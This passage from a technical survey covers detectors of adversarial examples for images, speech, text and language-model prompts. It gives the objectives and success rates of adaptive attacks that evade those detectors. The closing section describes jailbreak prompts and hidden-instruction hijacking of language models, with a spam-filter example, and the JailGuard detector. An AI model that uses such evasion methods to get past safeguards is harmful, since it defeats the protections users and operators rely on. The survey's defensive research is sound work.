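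The bottom row is more informative because it shows detectors that disagree. The Gong and Metzen detectors each caught about four fifths of the examples that evaded the Feinman detector. Yet images that evade all three lie an average distance of 0.18 from the originals. Low transfer shows that attacks on one detector usually don't evade the others, but a defender can't infer from it that evading all three requires large changes to an image.

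### Many diverse weak defences

Three detectors may be too few. In *ATHENA*, Meng, Su and colleagues (2020) accept that attackers can easily circumvent small sets of weak defences, but argue that a large, varied set is harder to circumvent. Each of their weak defences is a classifier trained on images given one transformation, such as a rotation, a shift, compression or noise removal. They built 72 of these for MNIST and 22 for CIFAR-100. ATHENA combines the classifiers' outputs by majority vote or averaging and always outputs a label, so it corrects predictions instead of rejecting images.

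Combining the defences helped against static attackers. For one set of JSMA examples on CIFAR-100, a weak defence picked at random gave a wrong label 52.25% of the time, and an adversarially trained network did so 50.4% of the time. Averaging the logits of all 22 defences lowered the error rate to 34.64%. Larger ensembles were also more dependable. Meng and colleagues drew five random ensembles of each size from 2 to 14 members and tested them on Carlini-Wagner examples. The error rate of the worst ensemble fell from 50% to 26% as the size increased.

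These errors are still far from independent. If 22 classifiers were each right 48% of the time and their mistakes fell at random among the other 99 classes, the correct class would win the vote almost every time. The ensemble's error rate was 34.64%, so many of the examples must mislead a large part of the ensemble at once, even though the attacker targeted only the undefended classifier.

Meng and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the whole ensemble. Their greedy attack picks a member that still gives the correct label, adds a small FGSM change computed for that member, checks which other members now fail, and repeats. It stops when it has fooled enough members or when the total change, measured as its L2 norm divided by that of the image, exceeds a limit.

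At a limit of 0.05, the attack fooled the majority vote on 7.4% of 500 CIFAR-100 images. At 0.275, it succeeded on 71.8%, and the examples fooled an average of 18 of the 22 members. Meng and colleagues point out that the strongest examples took 34 seconds each, 170 times as long as a static attack, and that the images looked heavily distorted. But these images had an average relative distortion of 0.219, only 12% above the 0.196 of the strongest FGSM examples in their static tests.

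The greedy attack is also a weak test. It works on one member at a time with a single-step method, and it never checks whether a later change has restored the correct label for a member it fooled earlier. The attack on specialists+1 avoided both problems by adding up the penalties for all the networks.

Meng and colleagues' other adaptive attack comes closer to that. It averages the objective over all the members the attacker knows, and it succeeded more often as the attacker gained access to more of them, without needing larger changes. But each example also had to keep working under random rotations of up to 20 degrees, shifts of up to a quarter of the image, and noise. An attacker doesn't need this to fool the fixed ensemble, so the attack may have been harder than necessary.

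Meng and colleagues put Feinman and colleagues' adversarial detector in front of the ensemble as another safeguard. On MNIST it caught 89.8% of the greedy attack's examples, but the attack was not designed to evade it.

### What later attacks did to ensembles

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) broke thirteen defences, including three ensembles designed for diversity, though it did not examine ATHENA. One of these ensembles combined networks of different numerical precision. The attacks on the other two show how an ensemble can look much stronger than it is.

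One group had trained the members of an ensemble to disagree about the wrong classes while agreeing on the right one. On CIFAR-10, with changes of at most 0.01 per pixel value, they reported an accuracy of 48% under attack. Their attacks had taken only ten steps. The new attack began with ordinary PGD and improved it bit by bit:

| Change to the attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| As originally reported | 48% |
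| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| The different attack repeated | 0% |

The other attack starts from a heavily distorted image that the ensemble already misclassifies and moves back towards the original image along the decision boundary. It doesn't exploit any flaw specific to the ensemble. The ensemble's diversity had slowed the search, and the original test ended too early to show this.

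The other ensemble used an error-correcting code, which gave each class a codeword of zeros and ones. A separate network predicted each digit, and the system chose the class with the nearest codeword, so that a few fooled networks would not change the result. Its designers reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when each pixel could change by up to 0.031, and nearly 40% when the limit was 0.5. The second figure is implausible, because a change of 0.5 is enough to turn any image into the same uniform grey.

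The cause was numerical instability in the gradient, which arose because the code that combined the networks' outputs applied several functions in a row. When the attackers removed these functions and used the Carlini-Wagner penalty, accuracy at 0.031 fell below 20%. Trying every wrong class as a target, with five random starts each, brought it below 5%. These results give reason to distrust a high accuracy measured with a single adaptive attack on any ensemble, though they don't settle how ATHENA would fare, since it has more members and also transforms the image.

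### Training the ensemble as one model

Combining networks has measurably improved accuracy under attack when the defender trained them together against attacks on the whole ensemble. In *Strength in Numbers*, Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) averaged the predictions of two or more networks on CIFAR-10. In joint training, they attacked the averaged prediction at every step and adjusted all the networks to resist that attack. The table gives accuracy under PGD attacks with progressively more steps and pixel changes of up to 8/255.

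| Model | No attack | 5 steps | 20 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 95% | 29% | 9% | 4% |
| Two ordinary networks | 95% | 52% | 38% | 2% |
| One adversarially trained network | 84% | 46% | 45% | 44% |
| One larger adversarially trained network | 85% | 48% | 47% | 47% |
| Two networks, adversarially trained together | 87% | 56% | 52% | 52% |

After five attack steps, the average of two ordinary networks looks far more robust than a single one, and even more robust than an adversarially trained network. After 500 steps, almost none of that robustness remains, so averaging the two weak models only delayed the attack.

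The pair trained together kept 52%. This was five points more than either the larger single network, which had about as many parameters, or two networks that Grefenstette and colleagues trained separately and then averaged. The gain therefore came from the joint training, not from the extra capacity or the averaging alone. Four networks trained together did no better than two under 20-step PGD.

The four-network ensemble was still stronger than any of its members. When Grefenstette and colleagues attacked the members one by one, accuracy ranged from 23.7% to 43.9%, while the ensemble kept 49.7% under their strongest attack. They tried several objectives and doubled the number of attack steps until accuracy stopped falling, though they can't rule out a better attack. The rise from 44% to 50% is useful, but it is much smaller than independent failures would allow. If the four members failed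 independently at these rates, all of them would fail on the same image only about 17% of the time.

### Fusing three scores

Researchers still propose combinations of weak signals. Gursoy and Mansard (2026), in *TriScore*, combine three scores from an unmodified ImageNet classifier to detect unfamiliar or attacked images:

- The energy score combines all the logits into one number, after subtracting each class's average logit, and is high when the classifier finds unusually little evidence for any class.
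- The boundary score estimates how small a change in a late layer of the network would close the gap between the top class and its nearest rivals.
- The consistency score measures how much the prediction changes when the detector flips the image or crops it to 90%, much as feature squeezing compares predictions before and after squeezing.

TriScore expresses each score in standard deviations from its average on legitimate images, then computes a weighted average that gives more weight to scores above the upper limit of their usual range. Suppose the standardised scores are 0.2, 0.1 and 1.7, and only the last exceeds its limit, by 1.2. The weights become 0.11, 0.11 and 0.79, and the combined score is 1.37, compared with 0.67 for a plain average. The rule lies between averaging the scores and taking the largest, which is what feature squeezing does.

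Against static attacks, TriScore had the highest average ROC-AUC of 16 detectors on each of four classifiers. The values were modest, between 0.62 and 0.72. At a false positive rate of 5%, the combination caught no more attacked images than the best single score:

| Classifier | Energy | Boundary | Consistency | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.4% | 8.8% | 13.3% | 13.2% |
| RegNet | 16.9% | 12.9% | 8.0% | 10.5% |
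| ViT-B/16 | 6.8% | 8.3% | 6.3% | 6.4% |
| Swin-T | 7.8% | 10.2% | 6.0% | 6.8% |

Each score caught between 1.6% and 9.2% of the images that both of the others missed, so the three complement one another. But each score was allowed 5% false positives on its own, whereas the combination was allowed only 5% in total, and this stricter limit cancelled the benefit. Gursoy and Mansard reply that the best score differs between classifiers and an operator doesn't know in advance which it will be. That is a fair argument for combining scores when the attack is static.

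#### An attacker who knows all three scores

Gursoy and Mansard also ran an adaptive attack, which many proposals omit. It used 40 steps of PGD with changes of up to 4/255, and each step combined two gradients, one to make the label wrong and one to lower the TriScore. They scaled both gradients to the same length, so a weight λ controlled the balance between them. They used a surrogate gradient for one part of the boundary score. The table gives the joint success rate when the detector rejects 5% of legitimate images.

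| Classifier | λ = 0 (static) | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.0% | 96.0% | 95.3% | 70.7% | 26.2% | 24.2% |
| RegNet | 44.7% | 97.2% | 97.1% | 87.4% | 17.6% | 14.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2% | 82.4% | 86.5% | 80.6% | 24.7% | 20.2% |
| Swin-T | 16.3% | 98.9% | 99.3% | 97.4% | 31.0% | 21.6% |

Depending on the classifier, the static attack succeeded on 16.3% to 77.0% of images and the best adaptive attack on 86.5% to 99.3%. Swin-T went from the lowest rate to the highest, so resistance to the static attack did not predict resistance to the adaptive one.

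The columns on the right show that testing an attack at only one weight can easily mislead. At λ = 4, the adaptive attack puts so much weight on evading the detector that it seldom also fools the classifier, and it is weaker than the static attack on three of the four classifiers. Kalita and Singh's attack failed in the same way at its highest weight. Gursoy and Mansard's finer search suggests that the best weight can be well below 1.

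The attacked images also evaded five simpler detectors at least 99% of the time, although the attack hadn't targeted them. One of these was an ordinary energy score, which is closely related to one of TriScore's components. Gursoy and Mansard therefore claim robustness only against attackers who don't adapt. They suggest a randomised or non-differentiable rule for combining the scores as future work. Attackers have defeated many defences of both kinds by using surrogate gradients and averaging over random draws, so such a rule would need an equally thorough test.

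### When a combination can help

Suppose a system combines several detectors and rejects any image that at least one of them rejects. An adversarial image must then evade every detector, so the system is at least as hard to evade as its strongest detector, as long as each detector keeps its threshold. If one detector is robust, the system is too, and the weak detectors mainly add false alarms. To keep the false positive rate steady, the operator then has to loosen the thresholds, including the strong detector's, which can make the combination weaker than the strong detector alone. The RegNet results show this kind of loss against static attacks, where adding two scores to the energy score cut detection from 16.9% to 10.5%.

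Combining detectors improves on the strongest one only if an attacker finds it hard to evade them all at once. A defender can test this by attacking each detector alone and then all of them together, with the same optimiser and the same kind of target, and comparing the distortions. For the squeezers, He and colleagues found that distortion rose by 23% on MNIST and not at all on CIFAR-10. A large rise would be encouraging, but each figure is only as reliable as the attack used to measure it, a problem that certified detectors avoid.

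A combination can also slow down an attacker who sees only the system's answers. Meng and colleagues ran HopSkipJump against an ensemble of 12 weak defences. With between 100 and 5,000 queries per image, the L2 distance between the original and the adversarial example was 1.4 to 16 times as large as for the undefended classifier. The ensemble gave less protection against an attacker who used the answers to train a substitute model and attacked that instead. With changes of up to 0.05 per pixel value, 60% of the examples made on the substitute fooled the ensemble, compared with 72% for the undefended classifier.

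## Comparing predictions across other transformations, models and media

Feature squeezing compares predictions that should agree. Later detectors kept this idea but changed what they compare. Some alter the image in other ways. Others compare the outputs of two models, or compare an object's label with the scene around it. Researchers have also applied the idea to speech, text and the prompts of language models. In every case, predictions for legitimate inputs must stay close together, or the detector rejects too many of them. It must also be hard for an attacker who knows what the detector compares to make the predictions agree on a wrong answer.

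To avoid false alarms on legitimate inputs, a transformation has to preserve their meaning, which requires something different in each medium. A person must still see the same thing in an altered image. Flipping a photograph of a cat from left to right preserves its meaning, but flipping a road sign with an arrow changes the instruction to drivers. A re-encoded recording must contain the same words, even if the voice sounds worse. In text, a detector has to replace words with others that mean nearly the same, and few words have exact synonyms. Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026), in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, note that developers must design such transformations separately for images, audio and text, and that the transformations also distort legitimate inputs.

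### Altered copies of an image

Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet (2026), in *AEGIS*, make ten randomly altered copies of each image. The alterations include flips, small shifts and rotations, changes in brightness, motion blur and JPEG compression. Another, called cutout, erases a patch of random size and position. Kalita and Singh's consistency score and TriScore rely on similar changes, but AEGIS computes five measures from the copies instead of one:

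- the share of copies whose label differs from the original's
- the share of copies that disagree with the most common label among the copies
- two measures of how similar the network's internal representations are, one from an early layer and one from a middle layer
- the average entropy of the predictions, which is high when the classifier spreads its probability over many classes

The first two measures can differ widely. If the classifier labels the original "truck" and all ten copies "cat", the first measure is 1, its maximum, because every copy's label differs from the original's, while the second is 0, because the copies all have the same label. If it labels five copies "truck" and five "cat", both measures are 0.5.

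A final classifier combines the five measures. AEGIS also includes a separate network that learns to recognise particular attacks from examples. On Tiny-ImageNet, the system separated attacked from clean images with a ROC-AUC of 0.961 for FGSM and 0.942 for PGD. It did worse on adversarial patches (0.910), changes to texture and material (0.894), and geometric changes such as rotation (0.883). It scored 0.865 on a mixture of PGD and geometric changes that was absent from training.

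The altered copies account for only part of this. Removing them lowered the overall ROC-AUC from 0.921 to 0.881, and removing the network that recognises attacks lowered it to 0.875. That network had trained on the same five kinds of attack as the main test. Boughdiri and colleagues state that they trained the final classifier on clean images only, but it sorts images into one clean class and five attack classes, which it could hardly learn without examples of each.

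The detector was tested on adversarial examples made using other networks, with ROC-AUCs of 0.882 to 0.912, but not on attacks optimised against it. The paper lists such adaptive attacks as a remaining risk. Random alterations don't remove this risk, because an attacker can average over them with the methods that worked against random squeezing.

An attack can also serve as the transformation. Morimoto and colleagues describe an earlier detector, Attack as Defense, which attacks every incoming image and measures how much effort it takes to change the label. An adversarial example that has barely crossed the decision boundary changes label after a few steps, while a legitimate image usually takes more. Their own method continues the attack until the label changes and outputs the new label, which is often the correct one. They acknowledge that examples far from the boundary are harder to correct.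 An attacker could produce such examples by raising the confidence parameter κ, as Sharma and Chen did against feature squeezing.

### Two models on one image

A self-driving car may already run several models on each camera image. An object detector draws a labelled box around each object, and an instance segmentation model labels each object and marks its pixels. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, 2026) compares the two outputs to detect attacks. The method doesn't need to transform the image, but the two models have to agree on ordinary street scenes.

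Two detections match if they have the same label and overlap enough. The measure of overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and a typical minimum is 50%. If the object detector finds N₁ objects, the segmentation model finds N₂ and M of them match, the consistency score is the harmonic mean of M/N₁ and M/N₂, which simplifies to

C = 2M / (N₁ + N₂)

If one model finds ten objects and the other finds eight, with seven matches between them, the score is 14/18, or 0.78. A score of 1 means complete agreement, so this detector rejects images with low scores, whereas feature squeezing rejects images with high scores.

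#### Results for 30 pairs of models

Chen and colleagues paired each of six object detectors with each of five segmentation models and tested the 30 pairs on 1,000 images from BDD100K, a collection of driving scenes. They attacked each of the 11 models with 40 steps of PGD and changes of up to 16/255. The ROC-AUC was above 0.85 for every pair, whichever of its two models they attacked, and above 0.95 for most pairs. It reached 0.999 for the best pairs, in which both models belonged to the R-CNN family and used a ResNet as their backbone, the part of the network that extracts features from the image.

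Similar models did best, which is surprising because attacks transfer more easily between them and can fool both. Chen and colleagues measured accuracy by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100. An attack on Faster R-CNN, an object detector, lowered its mAP from 30.2 to 0.18. The attack transferred to Mask R-CNN, a segmentation model with the same backbone, and lowered its mAP from 19.8 to 1.5. The mAP of Mask2Former, a segmentation model with a different design, fell only from 21.0 to 9.4.

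The comparison still worked because the attack caused different errors in the two models. Faster R-CNN detected many more nonexistent objects than Mask R-CNN, especially riders and motorcycles. Two fooled object detectors are unlikely to match by accident, because their lists of boxes can differ in the number, position, size and label of the objects. Two fooled image classifiers can differ only in which wrong label they output, so they may well output the same one.

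Similar models also agreed more on clean images, which made a low score more informative. Mask2Former predicted many nonexistent objects even without an attack, so pairs that included it had lower scores on clean images and were harder to use for detection.

Stronger attacks were easier to detect, the opposite of what happened when feature squeezing was tested against PGD on CIFAR-10. The PGD attack used here is designed to cause as many errors as possible, and more errors mean more disagreement between the models. But a real attacker might want to hide only one stop sign. Suppose both models find the same 15 objects and the attack removes one from the object detector's list. The score is then 28/29, or 0.97. Clean images in the adaptive test averaged only 0.91, so no usable threshold would reject the attacked image.

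One missing sign makes a much larger difference in a scene with few objects. Chen and colleagues printed an altered stop sign and drove a test vehicle towards it from 50 metres away. The object detector missed the sign at 25 and 20 metres, but the segmentation model still found it, and the system logged an alert. This shows that the comparison can work on a real road, although the sign was designed to fool only one of the two models.

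#### An attacker who targets both models

Chen and colleagues then tried two stronger attacks. The joint attack raises the errors of both models at once. The adaptive attack also tries to make their outputs agree, using the objective

β · L_con + (1 − β) · (L_det + L_seg)

L_det and L_seg are the losses of the two models. L_con is the cosine similarity between the objects they propose, before the models discard duplicate boxes, and β sets how much agreement counts. The table gives the results:

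| Attack | Object detection mAP | Segmentation mAP | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 19.8 | 0.91 |
| On the object detector | 0.04 | 7.1 | 0.10 |
| On the segmentation model | 18.2 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Joint | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Adaptive | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.52 |

The adaptive attack made the outputs agree more, but still much less than on clean images. Even with β at 0.995, the detector had a ROC-AUC of 0.95, so Chen and colleagues conclude that it withstands the attack. Feature squeezing did worse against Yu and colleagues' adaptive attack on photographs, though an attacker could improve on Chen and colleagues' attack in several ways.

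The mAP figures match only one of the 30 pairs, a RetinaNet detector with a Mask R-CNN, so the table probably covers that pair alone. The ROC-AUC fell as β rose to the highest value shown, and Chen and colleagues see room to improve the objective. The attack adjusted the proposed objects, many of which never reach the final lists that determine the score. It nearly destroyed both models' accuracy, which is far more damage than an attacker needs to do to hide a single object. A fairer test would remove the same object from both outputs and leave the rest unchanged.

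The method adds little computation where a vehicle already runs both models. The pair of Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN processed 20 images per second, compared with 11 for a version of Faster R-CNN modified to resist attacks. The pair detected 99.9% of the static attacks on Faster R-CNN, but the comparison does not include a false positive rate.

### An object and its surroundings

Checking each object separately keeps one error from being lost among many correct detections. A stop sign usually stands near a junction, perhaps beside a crossing and a street name. If an attack makes a detector label it a speed limit sign, the new label may not fit the rest of the scene. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2020) built the SCEME system on this observation in *Connecting the Dots*.

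SCEME works with Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions that may contain objects and then labels each one. For every region, SCEME builds a context profile, which records the region's visual features and how information from other regions and the whole scene modifies them. Li and colleagues trained an autoencoder for each class to reproduce the profiles of legitimate objects. SCEME passes each region's profile to the autoencoder for the class that Faster R-CNN predicted, and rejects the region if the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold. If an attack makes Faster R-CNN label a stop sign "speed limit", the speed-limit autoencoder receives the profile of a stop sign, which it reproduces badly.

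#### Feature squeezing on image regions

Li and colleagues used feature squeezing as a baseline. They cut the objects out of the scenes and trained a separate classifier to label the cutouts. A pooling layer let the classifier accept regions of different sizes. They then applied the original squeezers with their published settings. The classifier was correct on 95.6% of objects in PASCAL VOC, which has 20 categories, and on 87.1% in COCO, which has 80.

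The attacks gave an object the wrong label, hid it or made a nonexistent one appear. The digital versions could change any pixel within the object's outline. The physical versions imitated printed stickers, which Li and colleagues added to the images digitally. The table gives ROC-AUCs:

| Attack | VOC, feature squeezing | VOC, SCEME | COCO, feature squeezing | COCO, SCEME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
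| Digital, wrong label | 0.724 | 0.938 | 0.681 | 0.959 |
| Digital, hidden object | 0.620 | 0.981 | 0.682 | 0.984 |
| Digital, false object | 0.597 | 0.869 | 0.578 | 0.886 |
| Stickers, wrong label | 0.779 | 0.973 | 0.699 | 0.989 |
| Stickers, hidden object | 0.661 | 0.976 | 0.687 | 0.968 |
| Stickers, false object | 0.653 | 0.970 | 0.540 | 0.989 |

SCEME did far better than feature squeezing in every row. At a 5% false positive rate, SCEME caught 89% of 1,000 attacked stop signs and feature squeezing caught 3%. Feature squeezing therefore flagged a smaller share of the attacked signs than of the legitimate regions.

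However, the comparison may be unfair to feature squeezing. The attacks targeted Faster R-CNN, but feature squeezing ran on the separate classifier. If an attack failed to fool that classifier, the predictions before and after squeezing would both be correct, and the inconsistency score would be low even though Faster R-CNN had mislabelled the object. The classifier also seems to have had no class for background, so it could not correctly label a region with no object. This may be why feature squeezing did worst on false objects.

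Much of SCEME's advantage also came from something other than context. A version that used only each region's visual features caught 83% of the attacked stop signs at the same false positive rate, though those features already include some of the surroundings. Context mattered more when few false alarms were allowed. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the full system caught 54% of the signs and the reduced version caught 33%.

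Li and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows Faster R-CNN's weights and alters one object or background region. They did not test an attack designed to keep the reconstruction error low as well. An attacker able to alter several objects might make them consistent with one another. A successful attack on even one object can disrupt the check on its neighbours, and in one example, an attack on a horse caused SCEME to reject the person next to it.

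### Speech

A speech recogniser outputs a sentence, so a detector needs to measure the distance between texts. *WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) transcribes a recording and a transformed copy, then computes the character error rate between the two transcripts. This is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one transcript into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. Changing "call you back" into "call me back" takes three edits, and the longer sentence has 13 characters including spaces, so the rate is 3/13, or about 0.23. WaveGuard rejects the recording if the rate exceeds a threshold.

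The simplest audio transformations resemble image squeezers. One rounds each sound sample to 6 bits. Another reduces the sampling rate from 16 kHz to 6 kHz, then fills in the missing samples by interpolation. A third weakens very low and very high frequencies.

The other two transformations rebuild the recording from a compact description of the speech:

- A Mel spectrogram records how much energy the sound has over time in each of 80 frequency bands, spaced to match human hearing. It discards the phase of the sound waves, so the system has to estimate a new waveform.
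- Linear predictive coding (LPC) describes speech as a sound source that passes through a filter, much as sound from the vocal cords passes through the mouth and throat. The system keeps the filter settings and uses random noise as the new source.

All five transformations worked well against static attacks. Hussain and colleagues used 100 recordings for each attack. ROC-AUCs ranged from 0.93 to 1.00 for attacks with a chosen target phrase, and from 0.91 to 0.97 for an attack that added the same noise to every recording to garble the transcript. In one case, an attack made the recogniser output "browse to evil dot com", but after the Mel transformation it produced nearly the speaker's original sentence.

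#### Making both transcripts say the same thing

Their adaptive attacker looks for a change δ that gives the target phrase for both the recording and its transformed copy. If g is the transformation, τ the target phrase and ℓ the recogniser's loss, the attack minimises

c · ‖δ‖² + c₁ · ℓ(x + δ, τ) + c₂ · ℓ(g(x + δ), τ)

while no sample may change by more than a fixed limit. For rounding and filtering, Hussain and colleagues used the same surrogate gradient that works for image squeezers. For the other transformations, they wrote versions with usable gradients. The table gives the ROC-AUC against this attack, the average largest change to a sample, on a scale from −32,768 to 32,767, and the loudness of the added noise relative to the speech.

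| Transformation | ROC-AUC | Largest change | Relative loudness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 81 | −45.3 dB |
| Filtering | 0.45 | 92 | −44.1 dB |
| Rounding | 0.11 | 215 | −36.7 dB |
| Lower sampling rate | 0.31 | 342 | −32.7 dB |
| Mel spectrogram | 0.97 | 500 | −29.4 dB |
| LPC | 0.94 | 500 | −29.4 dB |
| Mel spectrogram, higher limit | 0.48 | 2,461 | −15.1 dB |
| LPC, higher limit | 0.21 | 2,167 | −16.7 dB |

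The three simpler transformations failed. Evading the filter took hardly more noise than fooling a recogniser with no detector. Evading the Mel and LPC transformations took much louder noise, at −15.1 dB relative to the speech. Its peaks are about 18% as high as those of the speech, compared with 0.6% for the noise that evaded the filter. Background noise in a quiet room is about 31 dB below a person talking, so a listener would notice the noise needed to evade Mel and LPC.

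Hussain and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the transformations themselves. Changes too small to hear mostly disappear when the system rebuilds the sound from a description of speech, so the attacker has to change something audible. In contrast, many image changes that people overlook survive rounding. They also argue that speech recognition gives the attacker a harder task than image classification, since both transcripts must match the target phrase from beginning to end. That can't be the whole explanation, because attacks met the same requirement against the three simpler transformations.

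As with the image squeezers, these distortions are upper bounds on the minimum an attacker needs. At the higher limit, the attack produced the exact target phrase from every original recording but from only 31% of the copies rebuilt from Mel spectrograms. The surrogate gradient that worked for rounding had failed on both the Mel and LPC transformations, which also suggests that they resist attack partly because optimising through them is difficult.

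An earlier speech detector compared the transcript of a recording's opening section with the same section of the full transcript, without transforming the audio. Hussain and colleagues report that later researchers evaded it every time, with little added noise, by including opening sections of different lengths in the attack's objective.

### Written text

Attacks on text classifiers often replace words with near-synonyms. *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues, 2020) found that the substitutes are usually rarer than the original words. In IMDb film reviews altered by an attack called PWWS, the original words were typically about 12 times as frequent in the training data as their substitutes.

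Their detector reverses this. It looks for words below a frequency threshold and replaces each with the most frequent word of similar meaning, taken from a dictionary of synonyms and a set of word vectors. Word vectors represent words as lists of numbers based on the contexts in which they occur. The detector then runs the classifier on both versions. If y is the label for the original text X, and X′ is the version with common words, it rejects the text when

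f(X)_y − f(X′)_y > γ

where f gives the classifier's probabilities and γ is the threshold. With two classes, a fall in this probability equals half the L1 inconsistency score. A rise doesn't count, because it supports the original label.

In one example, the classifier rates a description of a "smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" positive with a probability of 99.9%. The attack changes "smart" to "impertinent" and "sweet" to "odoriferous", and the classifier then rates it negative with a probability of 56.3%. When the detector changes both words back, the probability of "negative" falls to 0.1%, which gives a score of 0.562.

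Mozes and colleagues tested four attacks on RoBERTa, a language model they had trained to classify reviews as positive or negative. On full IMDb reviews, they detected 76.4% to 92.0% of successful attacks with a false positive rate of 9.3%. On the shorter texts in the SST-2 dataset, they detected 57.0% to 74.7% of successful attacks with a false positive rate of 11.4%. These false positive rates are about twice the target for feature squeezing.

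The replacements lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on legitimate reviews by only 0.2 percentage points on IMDb and 1.8 on SST-2. These small drops don't show that the replacements preserved meaning, because a review can stay positive while many of its details change. Opposites such as "good" and "bad" also often have similar word vectors, since they occur in similar sentences. A task that depends on exact wording, such as checking a contract, would need much stricter replacements.

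An attacker can evade the frequency check by using only common words. The detector never replaces words above the threshold, so these substitutions would remain, just as the 5-bit filter leaves an image unchanged if the attacker has already rounded it to 5 bits. In preliminary experiments, Mozes and colleagues tried a related restriction, allowing only substitutes as frequent as the original words. The attacks became much less successful because fewer words were available. However, Mozes and colleagues report no detection rates for the attacks that still succeeded, leaving open whether the detector would work against them.

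### Prompts and responses

Language models accept open-ended instructions, and detectors target two main kinds of attack on them. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce content it would normally refuse. A hijacking attack hides instructions in material the model processes, so that the model does the attacker's task instead of the user's. For example, a hidden instruction might make a spam filter answer "not spam" whatever the message contains.

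In *JailGuard*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) suggest that a small change can stop an attack prompt from working, because attackers build these prompts from careful templates or long searches. JailGuard makes several altered versions of a prompt, runs the model on each and compares the responses. The alterations are meant to preserve the request, so an ordinary question should still get much the same answer. JailGuard has 18 kinds of alteration for text and images, and its standard setting combines three.

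The responses have no fixed classes, so JailGuard can't add up changes in probability. The character error rate would be a poor substitute, because two correct answers to a question can use quite different words. Detectors of this kind therefore compare meaning. A common method converts each response into a vector so that texts with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors a and b measures their similarity:

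cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Suppose a detector makes four versions of a prompt and the model responds to each. If all four responses explain how to bake bread, every pair has a similarity near 1, however much the wording differs. If two responses are refusals and two give an answer, the refusals resemble each other but not the answers. JailGuard measures such differences with a divergence value and flags the prompt if the value exceeds a threshold.

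Zhang and colleagues tested JailGuard on 11,000 inputs that included 15 types of attack, using GPT-3.5 and MiniGPT-4, two models from 2023 that much stronger ones have since replaced. It classified 86.14% of the text inputs and 82.90% of the images correctly, at least 11.81 and 12.20 percentage points more than the detectors they compared it with. Reducing the number of altered versions of each input from eight to four lowered accuracy only slightly. But the model must generate a complete response to each version, which takes far more computation than running an image classifier four times.

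False alarms are a greater obstacle. The detector was right on a little over 80% of legitimate inputs, so it may flag nearly one in five. Some of these errors are probably hard to avoid, because a request for a poem or a list of ideas can produce very different responses even when the prompt stays the same. Zhang and colleagues also warn that the best settings depend on the model and that detection may be worse on new kinds of attack. The accuracy figures come from known attacks, so they reveal little about how well such detectors withstand attackers who know a detector is in use.
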